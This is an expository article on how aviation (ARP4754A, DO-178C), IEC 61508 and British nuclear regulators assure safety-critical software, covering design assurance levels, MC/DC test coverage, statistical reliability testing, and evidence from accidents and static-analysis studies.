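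Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement it would have brought if the versions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting brought only about a quarter of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The versions also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, than on ordinary ones.

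### Why more experiments would not help

All these experiments used programs that failed often enough to study. Carefully developed programs with far lower failure rates may fail independently, but Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment could establish that they do.

Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two given versions will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Now suppose a shared weakness makes them fail together once in ten million hours instead. A test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failure in either case, and an engineer who took the clean record as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand. To rule out the shared weakness, engineers would have to show that joint failures are rarer than the limit for the whole system, which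 takes as long as testing a single program to the same limit.

An experiment can therefore refute independence for unreliable programs but can't confirm it for very reliable ones. A model with a term for joint failures has the same problem, because someone has to measure that term or justify a formula for it. Butler and Finelli thought engineers could then only lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or stop trying to establish it by experiment, and they liked neither option.

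## What does a design assurance level require instead of a number?

Instead of an experiment, a design assurance level requires a set of checks that developers have to carry out and document. The process is easiest to follow for a single function. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and destroy its lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. (The design described here is invented and much simpler than a real one.)

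### From a hazard to a level

Makers of aircraft and their systems generally follow two guides from SAE International, a standards body. ARP4754 covers development, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment. The newest edition of ARP4754 is ARP4754B, but the FAA still formally recognises only ARP4754A, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that engineers start with the aircraft's functions and consider architecture later. When they define the functions, for example, they have not yet decided whether a computer will raise the spoilers.

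The engineers then classify the function's failure conditions by severity, a step called the functional hazard assessment. If the panels stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway, which might count as major. If they rise shortly before landing, the aircraft could drop to the ground, which is catastrophic. Rushby notes that a system that does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than one that does nothing. The function takes the level that matches its worst failure condition, so this one takes level A.

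Once the engineers have an architecture, they assign levels to systems and then to items, which are single pieces of hardware or software. Suppose one program decides when to raise the panels. A mistake in it could, on its own, raise them in flight, so the program is level A too. Running a second copy on another computer would not lower the level, because both copies would contain the same mistake.

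### Sharing the burden between items

The designers could also add a separate safeguard, such as a hydraulic valve with its own small controller that keeps pressure from the spoilers until the wheels are turning. The panels could then rise in flight only if the spoiler program and the valve controller both went wrong. ARP4754A calls such a minimal combination a functional failure set, and the required assurance may be shared among its members.

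Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues set out the rules in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels* and describe a tool that applies them. If a set can cause a catastrophic failure condition, the designers may develop either one member at level A or two members at level B. Any other members must reach at least level C. For a hazardous condition, all these levels are one step lower. An item must also meet the level it needs in every other set it belongs to, so a spoiler program that could cause a different catastrophe by itself would stay at level A.

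Designers may share levels in this way only if the members are independent. Their functions must not rest on shared requirements, and their developers must not work in a way that could introduce the same mistake into both. If the spoiler program and the valve controller both used the load on the wheels to detect landing, one wrong requirement about that load could make both fail. In this design the valve controller uses wheel speed instead. Even dissimilar programs can share a mistake. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), slides from an FAA conference, records that the draft of ARP4754A referred to "independence" rather than "dissimilarity".

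The choice between the options often depends on cost. In an example by Sorokos and colleagues, with made-up costs, an item costs 50 at level A, 40 at level B and 20 at level C. One item at A and one at C cost 70 in total, while two at B cost 80. Their tool searches for the cheapest allocation that the rules permit and treats all permitted allocations as equally safe.

ARP4754A does not permit two level C items for a catastrophic condition, even though together they would meet the limit if they failed independently, once in 100,000 hours each. The rules therefore do not come from multiplying failure rates. Knight and Leveson's experiment supports caution about assuming independence. But the claim that two level B items are as safe as one level A item is still a judgment, not a measurement.

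### What the fault tree leaves out

One way engineers use the fault tree for the spoilers is to combine the rates of random failures. If the spoiler computer breaks and sends a false command once in 100,000 hours, and the valve sticks open equally often, both will happen in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

For development mistakes, engineers enter no rates in the fault tree and use it only to find which combinations of items could cause the failure condition. Sorokos and colleagues point out that these combinations are the functional failure sets, so engineers can use the tree to see which assurance levels the rules allow.

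The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore covers a broken memory chip in the spoiler computer but not mistakes in the program stored on that chip.

The levels do not set failure rates for software, though summaries of the scheme can obscure this. For example, Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* has a table with a failure rate beside each level, but these rates are the limits for the corresponding failure conditions.

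### What each level adds

For a software developer, a level amounts to a list of objectives, each describing a result the developer has to produce evidence of, such as tests covering all the high-level requirements. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, so good work on one does not make up for failure on another.

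The numbers below come from Rapita Systems. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the same totals.

| Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | 26 | 5 | Plans, control of versions, high-level requirements and tests that cover them |
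| C | 62 | 8 | Low-level requirements, architecture, review of source code, statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 21 | Decision coverage, further checks on design and code, more independent checking |
| A | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage, checks on code added by the compiler, still more independent checking |

The objectives fill ten tables, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists by name. Five tables cover verification and one covers development. The other four cover planning, configuration management (tracking versions and changes), quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

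The largest step is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C, starting at level D and building up to A. At level D, the argument rests mainly on the claims that the high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs and that the finished program satisfies them. Nobody has to verify the design in between. At level C, the developers also have to show that the architecture and the detailed requirements are sound, which accounts for many of the added objectives.

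Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but developers have to meet twelve more of them with independence, which means that someone other than the author of a requirement or piece of code checks it. A tool may sometimes do this check instead. At levels A and B, for example, an independent person has to confirm that the software's requirements comply with the system's and that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. At level A, independent checks also cover the architecture and the test procedures and results. At levels C and D, independence mostly applies to quality assurance, whose staff check that the team has followed its own plans.

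Requirements vary by level in a similar way before any software exists. According to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, someone independent should validate an aircraft's system requirements at levels A and B, which means checking that they are the right ones. Someone independent should also verify that the system meets all its requirements at level A and its safety requirements at level B.

DO-178C does not prescribe how a team organises its work. Umer compared two similar projects at one aerospace company. One followed the traditional sequence from requirements to testing, and the other used short cycles based on Scrum, a common way of running software teams. The Scrum project met the level A objectives with 76% less effort per requirement and less than half as many defects for its size. Two projects are too few to show that Scrum caused the difference. But if both worked to level A,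 projects at the same level can have defect rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

### Tracing code to requirements and back

Above level D, developers write the software's requirements in at least two layers. High-level requirements describe what the program must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. For the spoilers, a high-level requirement might be to raise the panels when the pilots have armed the system and the wheels on at least one side carry weight. The low-level requirement would specify which signals to read and how often, and the programmer would turn it into a line such as "if armed and (left loaded or right loaded)".

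The developers record links between the layers, the code and the tests. Reviewers follow these links down to look for requirements that lack code or tests, and up to look for code that no requirement calls for.

Suppose a programmer has added a few lines that raise the panels when a mechanic plugs in a test device. Even if the lines work perfectly, the developers have to remove them or write a requirement for them, because they don't trace to any existing requirement. Engineers call a requirement "derived" if it emerges during software design and does not trace directly to the needs of the system. Safety engineers must then consider how the derived requirement could affect the whole aircraft, including what would happen if the test signal appeared in flight.

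People can overlook lines of code or link them to the wrong requirement, so developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. If the tests never run some lines, a test may be missing, the requirements may be incomplete, or the program may not need those lines.

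Hayhurst and colleagues warn against closing such a gap by reading the code and writing a test to fit it. A test written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, and its author will tend to accept whatever the program does as correct.

### Four tests out of eight

Higher levels require stricter test coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

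The spoiler program's decision has the form A and (B or C). Its three conditions can combine in eight ways.

| Test | Armed (A) | Left side loaded (B) | Right side loaded (C) | Raise the panels? | Chosen for MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes | |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes | Chosen |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes | Chosen |
| 4 | True | False | False | No | Chosen |
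| 5 | False | True | True | No | |
| 6 | False | True | False | No | Chosen |
| 7 | False | False | True | No | |
| 8 | False | False | False | No | |

Tests 2 and 6 differ only in A and have different results, so they show that A alone can change the result. Tests 2 and 4 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. In general, a decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

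Tests that meet a weaker coverage measure can miss more errors. Test 1 alone gives statement coverage of the line that raises the panels, because it executes that line. Tests 1 and 8 together give decision coverage, but both would still pass if the programmer had written "A and B and C", "A or B or C" or just "A".

Even MC/DC can miss mistakes. If the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C", tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 all pass, even though they achieve full MC/DC of the faulty line. During a take-off run, with the system not armed and both sides loaded, the program would raise the panels. Test 7 in place of test 6 would have exposed the mistake, and so would test 5. A tester working from the requirements would probably include test 5 anyway, because an aircraft on the ground with its spoilers switched off is an ordinary situation. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore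 insist that coverage is a measure of testing, not a method.

The extra requirement at level A affects a minority of decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues report about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five level A units from two aircraft models. About 81% contained a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. But two expressions had 36 conditions or more. With 36 separate inputs, testing every combination at a hundred tests per second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. NASA advises its engineers to rewrite requirements, where possible, to avoid such compound conditions.

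Tests that cover all the source code can still miss some of the machine code that runs on the aircraft. A compiler can turn one line of source into several instructions, including branches that the programmer never wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which execute every source statement may execute 75% or fewer of the statements in the machine code. At level A, developers therefore have to separately examine any machine code that they cannot trace to the source.

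Rushby thinks MC/DC leads developers to write detailed requirements as well as test thoroughly. Tests based on vague requirements would not exercise every condition in the code, so developers who need full coverage have to write requirements with nearly the same branches as the program. The measurement also exposes code that can never run as intended. A manufacturer may propose a different method if it serves the intent of an objective, but most of these intents are unwritten, so a substitute might test the code just as well and still let vague requirements through.

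### What the scheme assumes

A software team's work depends on decisions made before it begins. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on requirements from the system's designers. If the hazard assessment had wrongly classed a spoiler deployment in flight as major, the team could have met all 62 objectives of level C without measuring decision coverage.

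The scheme also assumes that people can write down what they want the program to do. Suppose the aircraft lands so gently on a wet runway that neither side carries enough weight to trigger its sensor. The panels stay down when the pilots most need them, although the program meets all its requirements and passes every test. Requirements-based testing includes abnormal inputs, but someone still has to decide how the program should respond to them. Rushby attributes essentially all failures of flight software to faulty requirements, which suggests that this assumption is weaker than the others.

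Each piece of code must also trace to a requirement. This is difficult even in conventional programs, because programmers almost always create structure that nobody could have predicted from the top-level specification. Developers write derived requirements to cover that structure. In a neural network, no single weight traces to a requirement. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer approach called Overarching Properties, which replaces long lists of objectives with three claims: the designers have captured the intent correctly, the system is correct with respect to that intent, and anything it does beyond the intent is harmless. A developer could then keep code that has no requirement, but would have to show that it cannot endanger the aircraft.

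Finally, the checks have to find most of the mistakes. Reviews, tests and coverage measurements work in different ways, so one may catch a mistake that another misses, as test 5 would catch the misplaced bracket. DO-178C doesn't specify what share of the mistakes they should find together. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody had been able to define objective test measures of software quality, and that this was one reason for relying on structural coverage. Holloway and Graydon, working from DO-178C, found it hard to see why the evidence developers collect should justify the conclusions drawn from it.

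## How do IEC 61508 and nuclear regulators combine numbers with process rules?

Aviation applies its numbers to the whole aircraft and its levels to the software. Many other industries combine the two in one scheme by using IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment. The standard starts from the safety function, a complete protective action such as sensing that a chemical reactor is overheating, deciding to act and opening a relief valve. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much it must reduce risk.

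### Four bands of failure probability

Each level has a band of acceptable failure probabilities, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce from the standard.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

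The middle column is for functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the last column is for functions that act often or run all the time. The two columns agree for a function that has to act about once a year, because if it fails on one demand in 10,000, it fails about once in 88 million hours.

Engineers calculate the hardware's failure probability from the failure rates of its parts and compare it with the band. The standard has no such figure for the software. As Ladkin explains, its numerical requirements apply to safety functions, which always include some hardware, and concern random failures. The standard treats software failures as systematic.

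For software, IEC 61508 instead provides tables of techniques, rated as recommended or highly recommended for each level. It highly recommends probabilistic testing, which uses randomly chosen but realistic inputs, for validating software at SIL 4. DO-178C mostly lists results that developers have to achieve and leaves them more choice of methods.

### What "SIL 4 software" means

A program takes its level from the safety function it serves. If developers can't separate the code for that function from the rest of the program, the rest takes the same level, according to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Labelling a program "SIL 4" mainly indicates which development techniques applied. The level corresponds to a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, but the standard doesn't require anyone to show that the program is that reliable.

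The definitions in the standard make the mistake easy. They describe safety integrity as a probability, and software safety integrity as the part of it that relates to failures caused by software. Even Ladkin (2005), a specialist, put it loosely in *Taking Software Seriously*, which told software companies that for the most critical systems someone would have to demonstrate at most one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours "for the device running your software". Ladkin advised giving up such claims because nobody could demonstrate them.

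If a wrong output from the program is enough to defeat the safety function, the program still can't fail more often than the function's numerical limit allows. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that software therefore has a reliability requirement whether or not the standard states it, and that a function has not been shown to reach its SIL until someone shows that the software meets its part of the requirement. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown this to an assessor's satisfaction, and thought it should be routine. For a protective function at SIL 1 or SIL 2, a few thousand tests may be enough. For a SIL 4 function that runs continuously, it would again require billions of hours without failure.

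### Software with a long record

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a company whose sensors have gone decades without a failure caused by software. The sensors are older than IEC 61508, so their software was not developed to that standard. Nominally, the company would have to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application, replacing a proven program with an untried one.

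Annex D in Part 7 of the standard gives optional guidance on evaluating such programs statistically. It applies the zero-failure rule to past use. At 95% confidence, the failure-free experience it lists rises from 300 demands for SIL 1 to 300,000 for SIL 4, or, measured in operating hours, from three million to three billion. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers want to put their hours into the table and read off a level.

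Ladkin and Littlewood object that the annex doesn't make clear how much work developers must do first. The conditions for a valid test also apply to past use, so the developers have to show that the new use will have the same operational profile and that their records include every failure, even those that another fault concealed. Daniels and Tudor add that the evidence covers only the recorded version on the same hardware, so developers normally have to start collecting evidence again after an update.

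Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system. The client offers an assessor detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant function never failed. At 95% confidence, that is more than enough for the weaker limit of SIL 3, which is one failure in ten million hours. But it is only a third of the figure in Annex D, which uses the stricter limit of each SIL.

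The larger problem is deciding what the client has observed. An operating system's behaviour depends on what it has done since it started, so the only plausible unit of experience is a whole run from start-up to shutdown. The input to a run is everything the system receives during it, in order and with its timing, and such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the figures would be valid only if exactly the sequences in the logs occurred again, and they can't see how anyone could show that they would.

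This seems stricter than sampling requires, because a random sample can represent inputs it doesn't contain. But the client would still have to show that the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, which it can't do from logs of the old use alone.

Restarting doesn't always clear a system's earlier state either. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up to seed its random-number generator. According to one story, somebody noticed this and added code to set the memory to zero, after which the generator and some important kernel functions stopped working properly. One run can therefore affect the next, which breaks an assumption of the formula. Yet Annex D calls its approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

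### Sizewell B

A reactor protection system suits these statistics much better. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two such systems. During their design, a minister told Parliament that the primary system would use computers and protect against all faults, while the secondary system would cover only the more likely faults and would not use computers (Hansard, 1989).

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the target for the primary and secondary safety systems together as one failure in ten million demands (10⁻⁷). Typically, the primary system contributed 10⁻³ and the secondary 10⁻⁴. Multiplying these figures is justified only if the systems fail independently, and the argument for independence relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. The secondary system did not cover the rarer faults, so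 for those the plant had only the primary system's 10⁻³.

In *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) report that the common-mode failure rates assigned to the two systems, not random breakdowns, limited how much reliability the engineers could claim. A common-mode failure disables several redundant channels at once, as a mistake in a program they share can.

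The evidence for the primary system's software included an analysis with MALPAS, a tool that examines code without running it, according to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that testers also put the final version through 5,000 simulated demands. The tests supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, which requires about 4,600 demands without failure.

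Littlewood's earlier account of a test with about 46,000 demands doesn't fit these figures. But Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also give 10⁻³ as the requirement and say that statistical testing eventually demonstrated it with high confidence. The evidence therefore better supports the smaller test as the one the safety case needed.

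Several features of a reactor made this possible. Engineers can list the events that should trigger a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, and estimate how often each occurs. The protection system resets after every shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next. The correct response is also easy to recognise, because every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. These tests don't measure how often the system would shut the reactor down needlessly, which requires a separate analysis.

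### Credit for process, with a ceiling

In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study group chaired by Littlewood advised against safety cases that need software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate, and it considered the level that can be demonstrated "quite modest". The group also concluded that complying with the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for its purpose.

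ONR still cites that report for its rule that operators can't normally claim a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for any single computer-based safety system. To claim anything lower than about 3 × 10⁻¹, they need a case with two parts. One part, "production excellence", shows that the supplier followed good practice and the relevant standards. In the other, people independent of the supplier examine the finished system, preferably by different methods. If they find a significant number of faults, the operator must have them corrected and also re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere.

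ONR links its three safety classes to the techniques in IEC 61508, but gives limited numerical credit for them:

| Class of system | Techniques ONR initially expects | Failure probability it initially accepts | Best claim with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

For a class 1 system, developers must use the techniques for SIL 4 but may claim only the weakest figure in the SIL 4 band. The numbers in the table partly reflect a judgment about process. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on qualitative evidence, supported by statistical testing where suitable.

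Where a plant needs better protection than 10⁻⁴, ONR expects a second system based on simple hardware. Operators can't readily multiply the failure probabilities of two complex computer systems, because showing that such systems fail independently "remains an open question". Knight and Leveson's experiment is one reason for that caution.

Statistical tests can also find faults that compliance with standards has missed. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, tested a device that reads strain gauges. The device had to raise an alarm if the strain changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Earlier testing was extensive but had not covered this alarm. In more than 3,000 randomised tests, the device missed some changes just beyond the limit, because an undocumented feature rounded its time setting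 down to a multiple of five seconds. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests, with no failures.

Demonstrating that a device meets a moderate reliability target can be done at moderate cost. EDF showed with high confidence that a set of motor protection relays had a failure probability below 10⁻², for about £50,000 to £70,000. The work took around two years, including some delay from the pandemic.

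### What a missing number can hide

Numbers for software may also help engineers decide what to improve. British safety practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so engineers have to look for worthwhile reductions as well as meet a limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can miss some of these reductions if they leave software out of the calculation.

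Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. An analyst who has no figure for the program may enter an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. C then appears to account for almost all the risk, so improvements will start there. But if the program actually fails once in 100 uses, independently of the backup, the two fail together once in 10,000 uses, ten times as often as C. Making C perfect would then remove only 9% of the total risk, while making the backup ten times as reliable would remove 82%.

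A very pessimistic figure can mislead in the opposite direction. Research commissioned by ONR found that models of nuclear plants often combine cautious figures for software with best estimates for everything else, which can overstate software's share of the risk.

Ashmore thinks useful estimates are often possible. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs. Ashmore's test system ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could test them all within a day. Ashmore concedes that this won't work for every program and that millions of hours of testing would be barely plausible. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such estimates, and developers who only follow a standard may miss the improvements.

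Daniels and Tudor's criticism applies to this argument too. If a program's chance of failure isn't constant, engineers who rely on an estimate of one in 100 may also focus on the wrong part, and with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Daniels and Tudor would rather put effort into better requirements and mathematical proofs that code is correct. Littlewood and Strigini reply that misuse of the statistics is no reason to give them up, and that simple models work for many systems with modest targets.

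The choice in Ashmore's example doesn't depend on the program's exact failure probability. C is the larger risk only if the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would be evidence that it does. The research report for ONR recommends varying the software's failure probability in this way to see what changes. This is less helpful at aviation's limits. If C failed only once in a billion hours, the program would have to fail less than once in ten million hours to be the smaller risk, and showing that would require running a single copy for about 3,400 years without a failure.

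## Has process-based assurance kept software safe?

Civil aviation has graded its software by level since 1985, and its record since then is good. Around 2012, Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service that had been attributed to a software error. Ten years later, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, Daniels and Tudor made a narrower claim, that no hull loss (an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) in passenger service had been attributed to software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failing to implement its requirements. The claim doesn't cover injuries, near misses, military aircraft, or software that correctly implemented wrong requirements.

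Software has prevented accidents too. Rushby credits ground proximity warnings, which only software makes possible, with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes once accounted for half of all aviation deaths. It is harder to say how much the assurance levels have contributed to software's good safety record.

### What the accident record can show

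Nobody could have predicted this record from testing. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) estimates that realistic tests can demonstrate a dangerous failure rate no lower than about one in 10,000 hours. If each airliner had a hundred critical systems that failed that often, and every failure caused a crash, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents in the roughly 50 million hours that the world's jets fly each year. There are about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. Even if software had caused all of them, each system would have caused an accident only about once in 125 million hours. Bishop cites Shooman's *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (1996) for the conclusion that avionics perform far better than testing alone would give reason to expect.

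But most failures don't cause accidents. Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents in which software played a part. The programs involved must have flown far less than a billion hours, so Rushby thinks recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. That rate is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But it is an order-of-magnitude guess, and none of these failures destroyed an aircraft, so it doesn't prove that any program exceeded the limit.

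The crash record is well within aviation's overall allowance of one severe accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours. At 50 million hours a year, the world's jets would fly a billion hours in twenty years, and the allowance for that time would be a hundred crashes. But the record is little evidence about whether the limit for each failure condition is met, because checking that takes three billion hours and hardly any aircraft type flies that many.

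### Level A against level B

If the levels work as intended, level A code should contain fewer mistakes than level B code. One project compared the two on the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft with many safety-critical programs. The UK Ministry of Defence was buying the aircraft in the 1990s and wanted a detailed third-party assessment of these programs, which Granville and Harrison (1998) describe. German and Mooney (2001) reported on the work in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, and Andy German wrote about it again in the defence software journal CrossTalk (2003).

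The analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, brakes and fuel. The analysts checked, for example, that no path through a program read a variable before giving it a value, and that each output depended on the inputs named in the specification. In the most thorough checks, they worked out algebraically what each path would do and compared the result with the specification. They recorded each discrepancy as an anomaly.

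| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst program |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 |
| SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for high-integrity programs | 4 | Only one program |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At the average rate for Ada, a program of 100,000 lines would have about 2,500 anomalies, 25 of them relevant to safety. The analysts found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of level A and level B code, but German gives no separate figures for the two levels, so it is unclear how large a difference the comparison could have missed. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run, at both levels.

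A committee of the US National Academies drew a further conclusion in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It took the main difference between the levels to be MC/DC, the test coverage measure required only at level A. The result therefore suggested that MC/DC, at least as practised on this software, did not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects. In a survey the committee cites, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did. (If Rushby is right that MC/DC also makes developers write more detailed requirements, some of its benefit would come before anyone runs a test.)

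A more basic problem with the comparison is when the code was analysed. Dewi Daniels, Tudor's co-author, led one of the teams that analysed it. According to his post *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), the schedule was so tight that the teams analysed most of the software before it had been through full DO-178B verification. The extra tests for level A would mostly have come later, so similar anomaly rates at that stage are no evidence against those tests. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, an earlier post to the same mailing list, Daniels (2014) recalled that the anomalies ranged from defects affecting flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents.

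German drew the opposite lesson, that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. Daniels was recalling work from about twenty years earlier, but he had done some of it himself and gives a specific reason why the comparison fails. The study is therefore weak evidence about MC/DC, and it includes no level C or D code, so it cannot show whether the lower steps matter.

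The anomaly counts are better evidence that suppliers differ, even when all of them are writing level A or level B software. The worst program had one anomaly for every two lines. Its design departed from the requirements, and its code departed from the design. Daniels understood that Lockheed cancelled that supplier's contract and bought the part elsewhere. The best C program had fewer anomalies for its size than the average Ada program.

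Static analysis also finds problems in software that has passed certification. Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, described examples from safety-critical systems and compared the search to looking for needles in haystacks.

### Wrong code and wrong requirements

DO-178C is mainly meant to make code match its requirements, so an accident counts against it most clearly when the code violated those requirements. The best-known recent accidents are the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels and Tudor explain that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the failure of a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

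The software would have passed further tests against the same requirements. The mistake came earlier, when engineers decided what the function should do and how dangerous a sensor failure would be. A catastrophic failure condition, which should never have occurred, happened twice in nineteen weeks.

The Airbus A320 had a real counterpart to the invented spoiler program. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, could deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. In Warsaw in 1993, that requirement delayed them after touchdown, and an A320 overran the runway. Another A320 overran in São Paulo in 2007. One of its thrust reversers was out of service, and the pilot moved only the other engine's lever to reverse. The software required both levers to be at idle or reverse before either reverser could deploy. Daniels and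 Tudor class both accidents as cases where the code correctly implemented unsafe requirements. The A320 was in service before DO-178B appeared, so the Warsaw accident is weak evidence about that edition.

Investigators can describe the same accident in other ways. The National Research Council lists the Warsaw accident as an example of mode confusion, in which a crew misunderstands what the automation is doing. A count of software accidents therefore depends partly on how the person counting divides the blame among programmers, system designers and pilots.

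Two incidents in 2005 are harder to sort:

- A Boeing 777 leaving Perth warned its pilots that it was flying too fast and also that it was close to stalling. An accelerometer had failed, and the unit that used it had recorded the failure. But after the power had been off and on again, the software did not recheck the accelerometer's status. The automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet before the pilot regained control and returned to Perth.
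- On an Airbus A340 flying to London, a computer that managed the fuel developed a fault. A working backup was available, but faulty logic in the software left the failing computer in charge. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate, and the pilot diverted to Amsterdam.

The National Research Council attributes the first to a software flaw and the second to faulty logic. Neither description makes clear whether a programmer departed from a requirement or followed a bad one. Rushby traces essentially all failures of flight software to requirements. He finds some of the flaws in incident reports so egregious that it is hard to see how they passed DO-178B, and he suspects a weak point where engineers turn system requirements into software requirements. The overflowing counter in the Boeing 787's generator controls looks more like a programming mistake, but Boeing found it before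 it caused an accident.

Other fields show a similar pattern. In a study of fatal accidents cited by the National Research Council, coding errors caused only 3% of the failures due to software developers' mistakes. Most came from misunderstood requirements or poorly designed controls and displays.

This is roughly what one would expect if DO-178B did its main task well. But it doesn't show that level A does the task better than level C, or that cheaper checks would have done worse.

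### The argument over evidence

Researchers have pointed out this gap for decades. McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, examined whether there was any evidence that risk varies with the level, and questioned assumptions behind the standards. He favoured evidence about the finished product over prescribed processes. Ladkin wrote in 2005 that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a process model of any kind and the quality of the product. Thomas (2017), one of the editors of the National Academies report, asked in the lecture *Safety-Critical Systems* whether safety standards are based on sound computer science.

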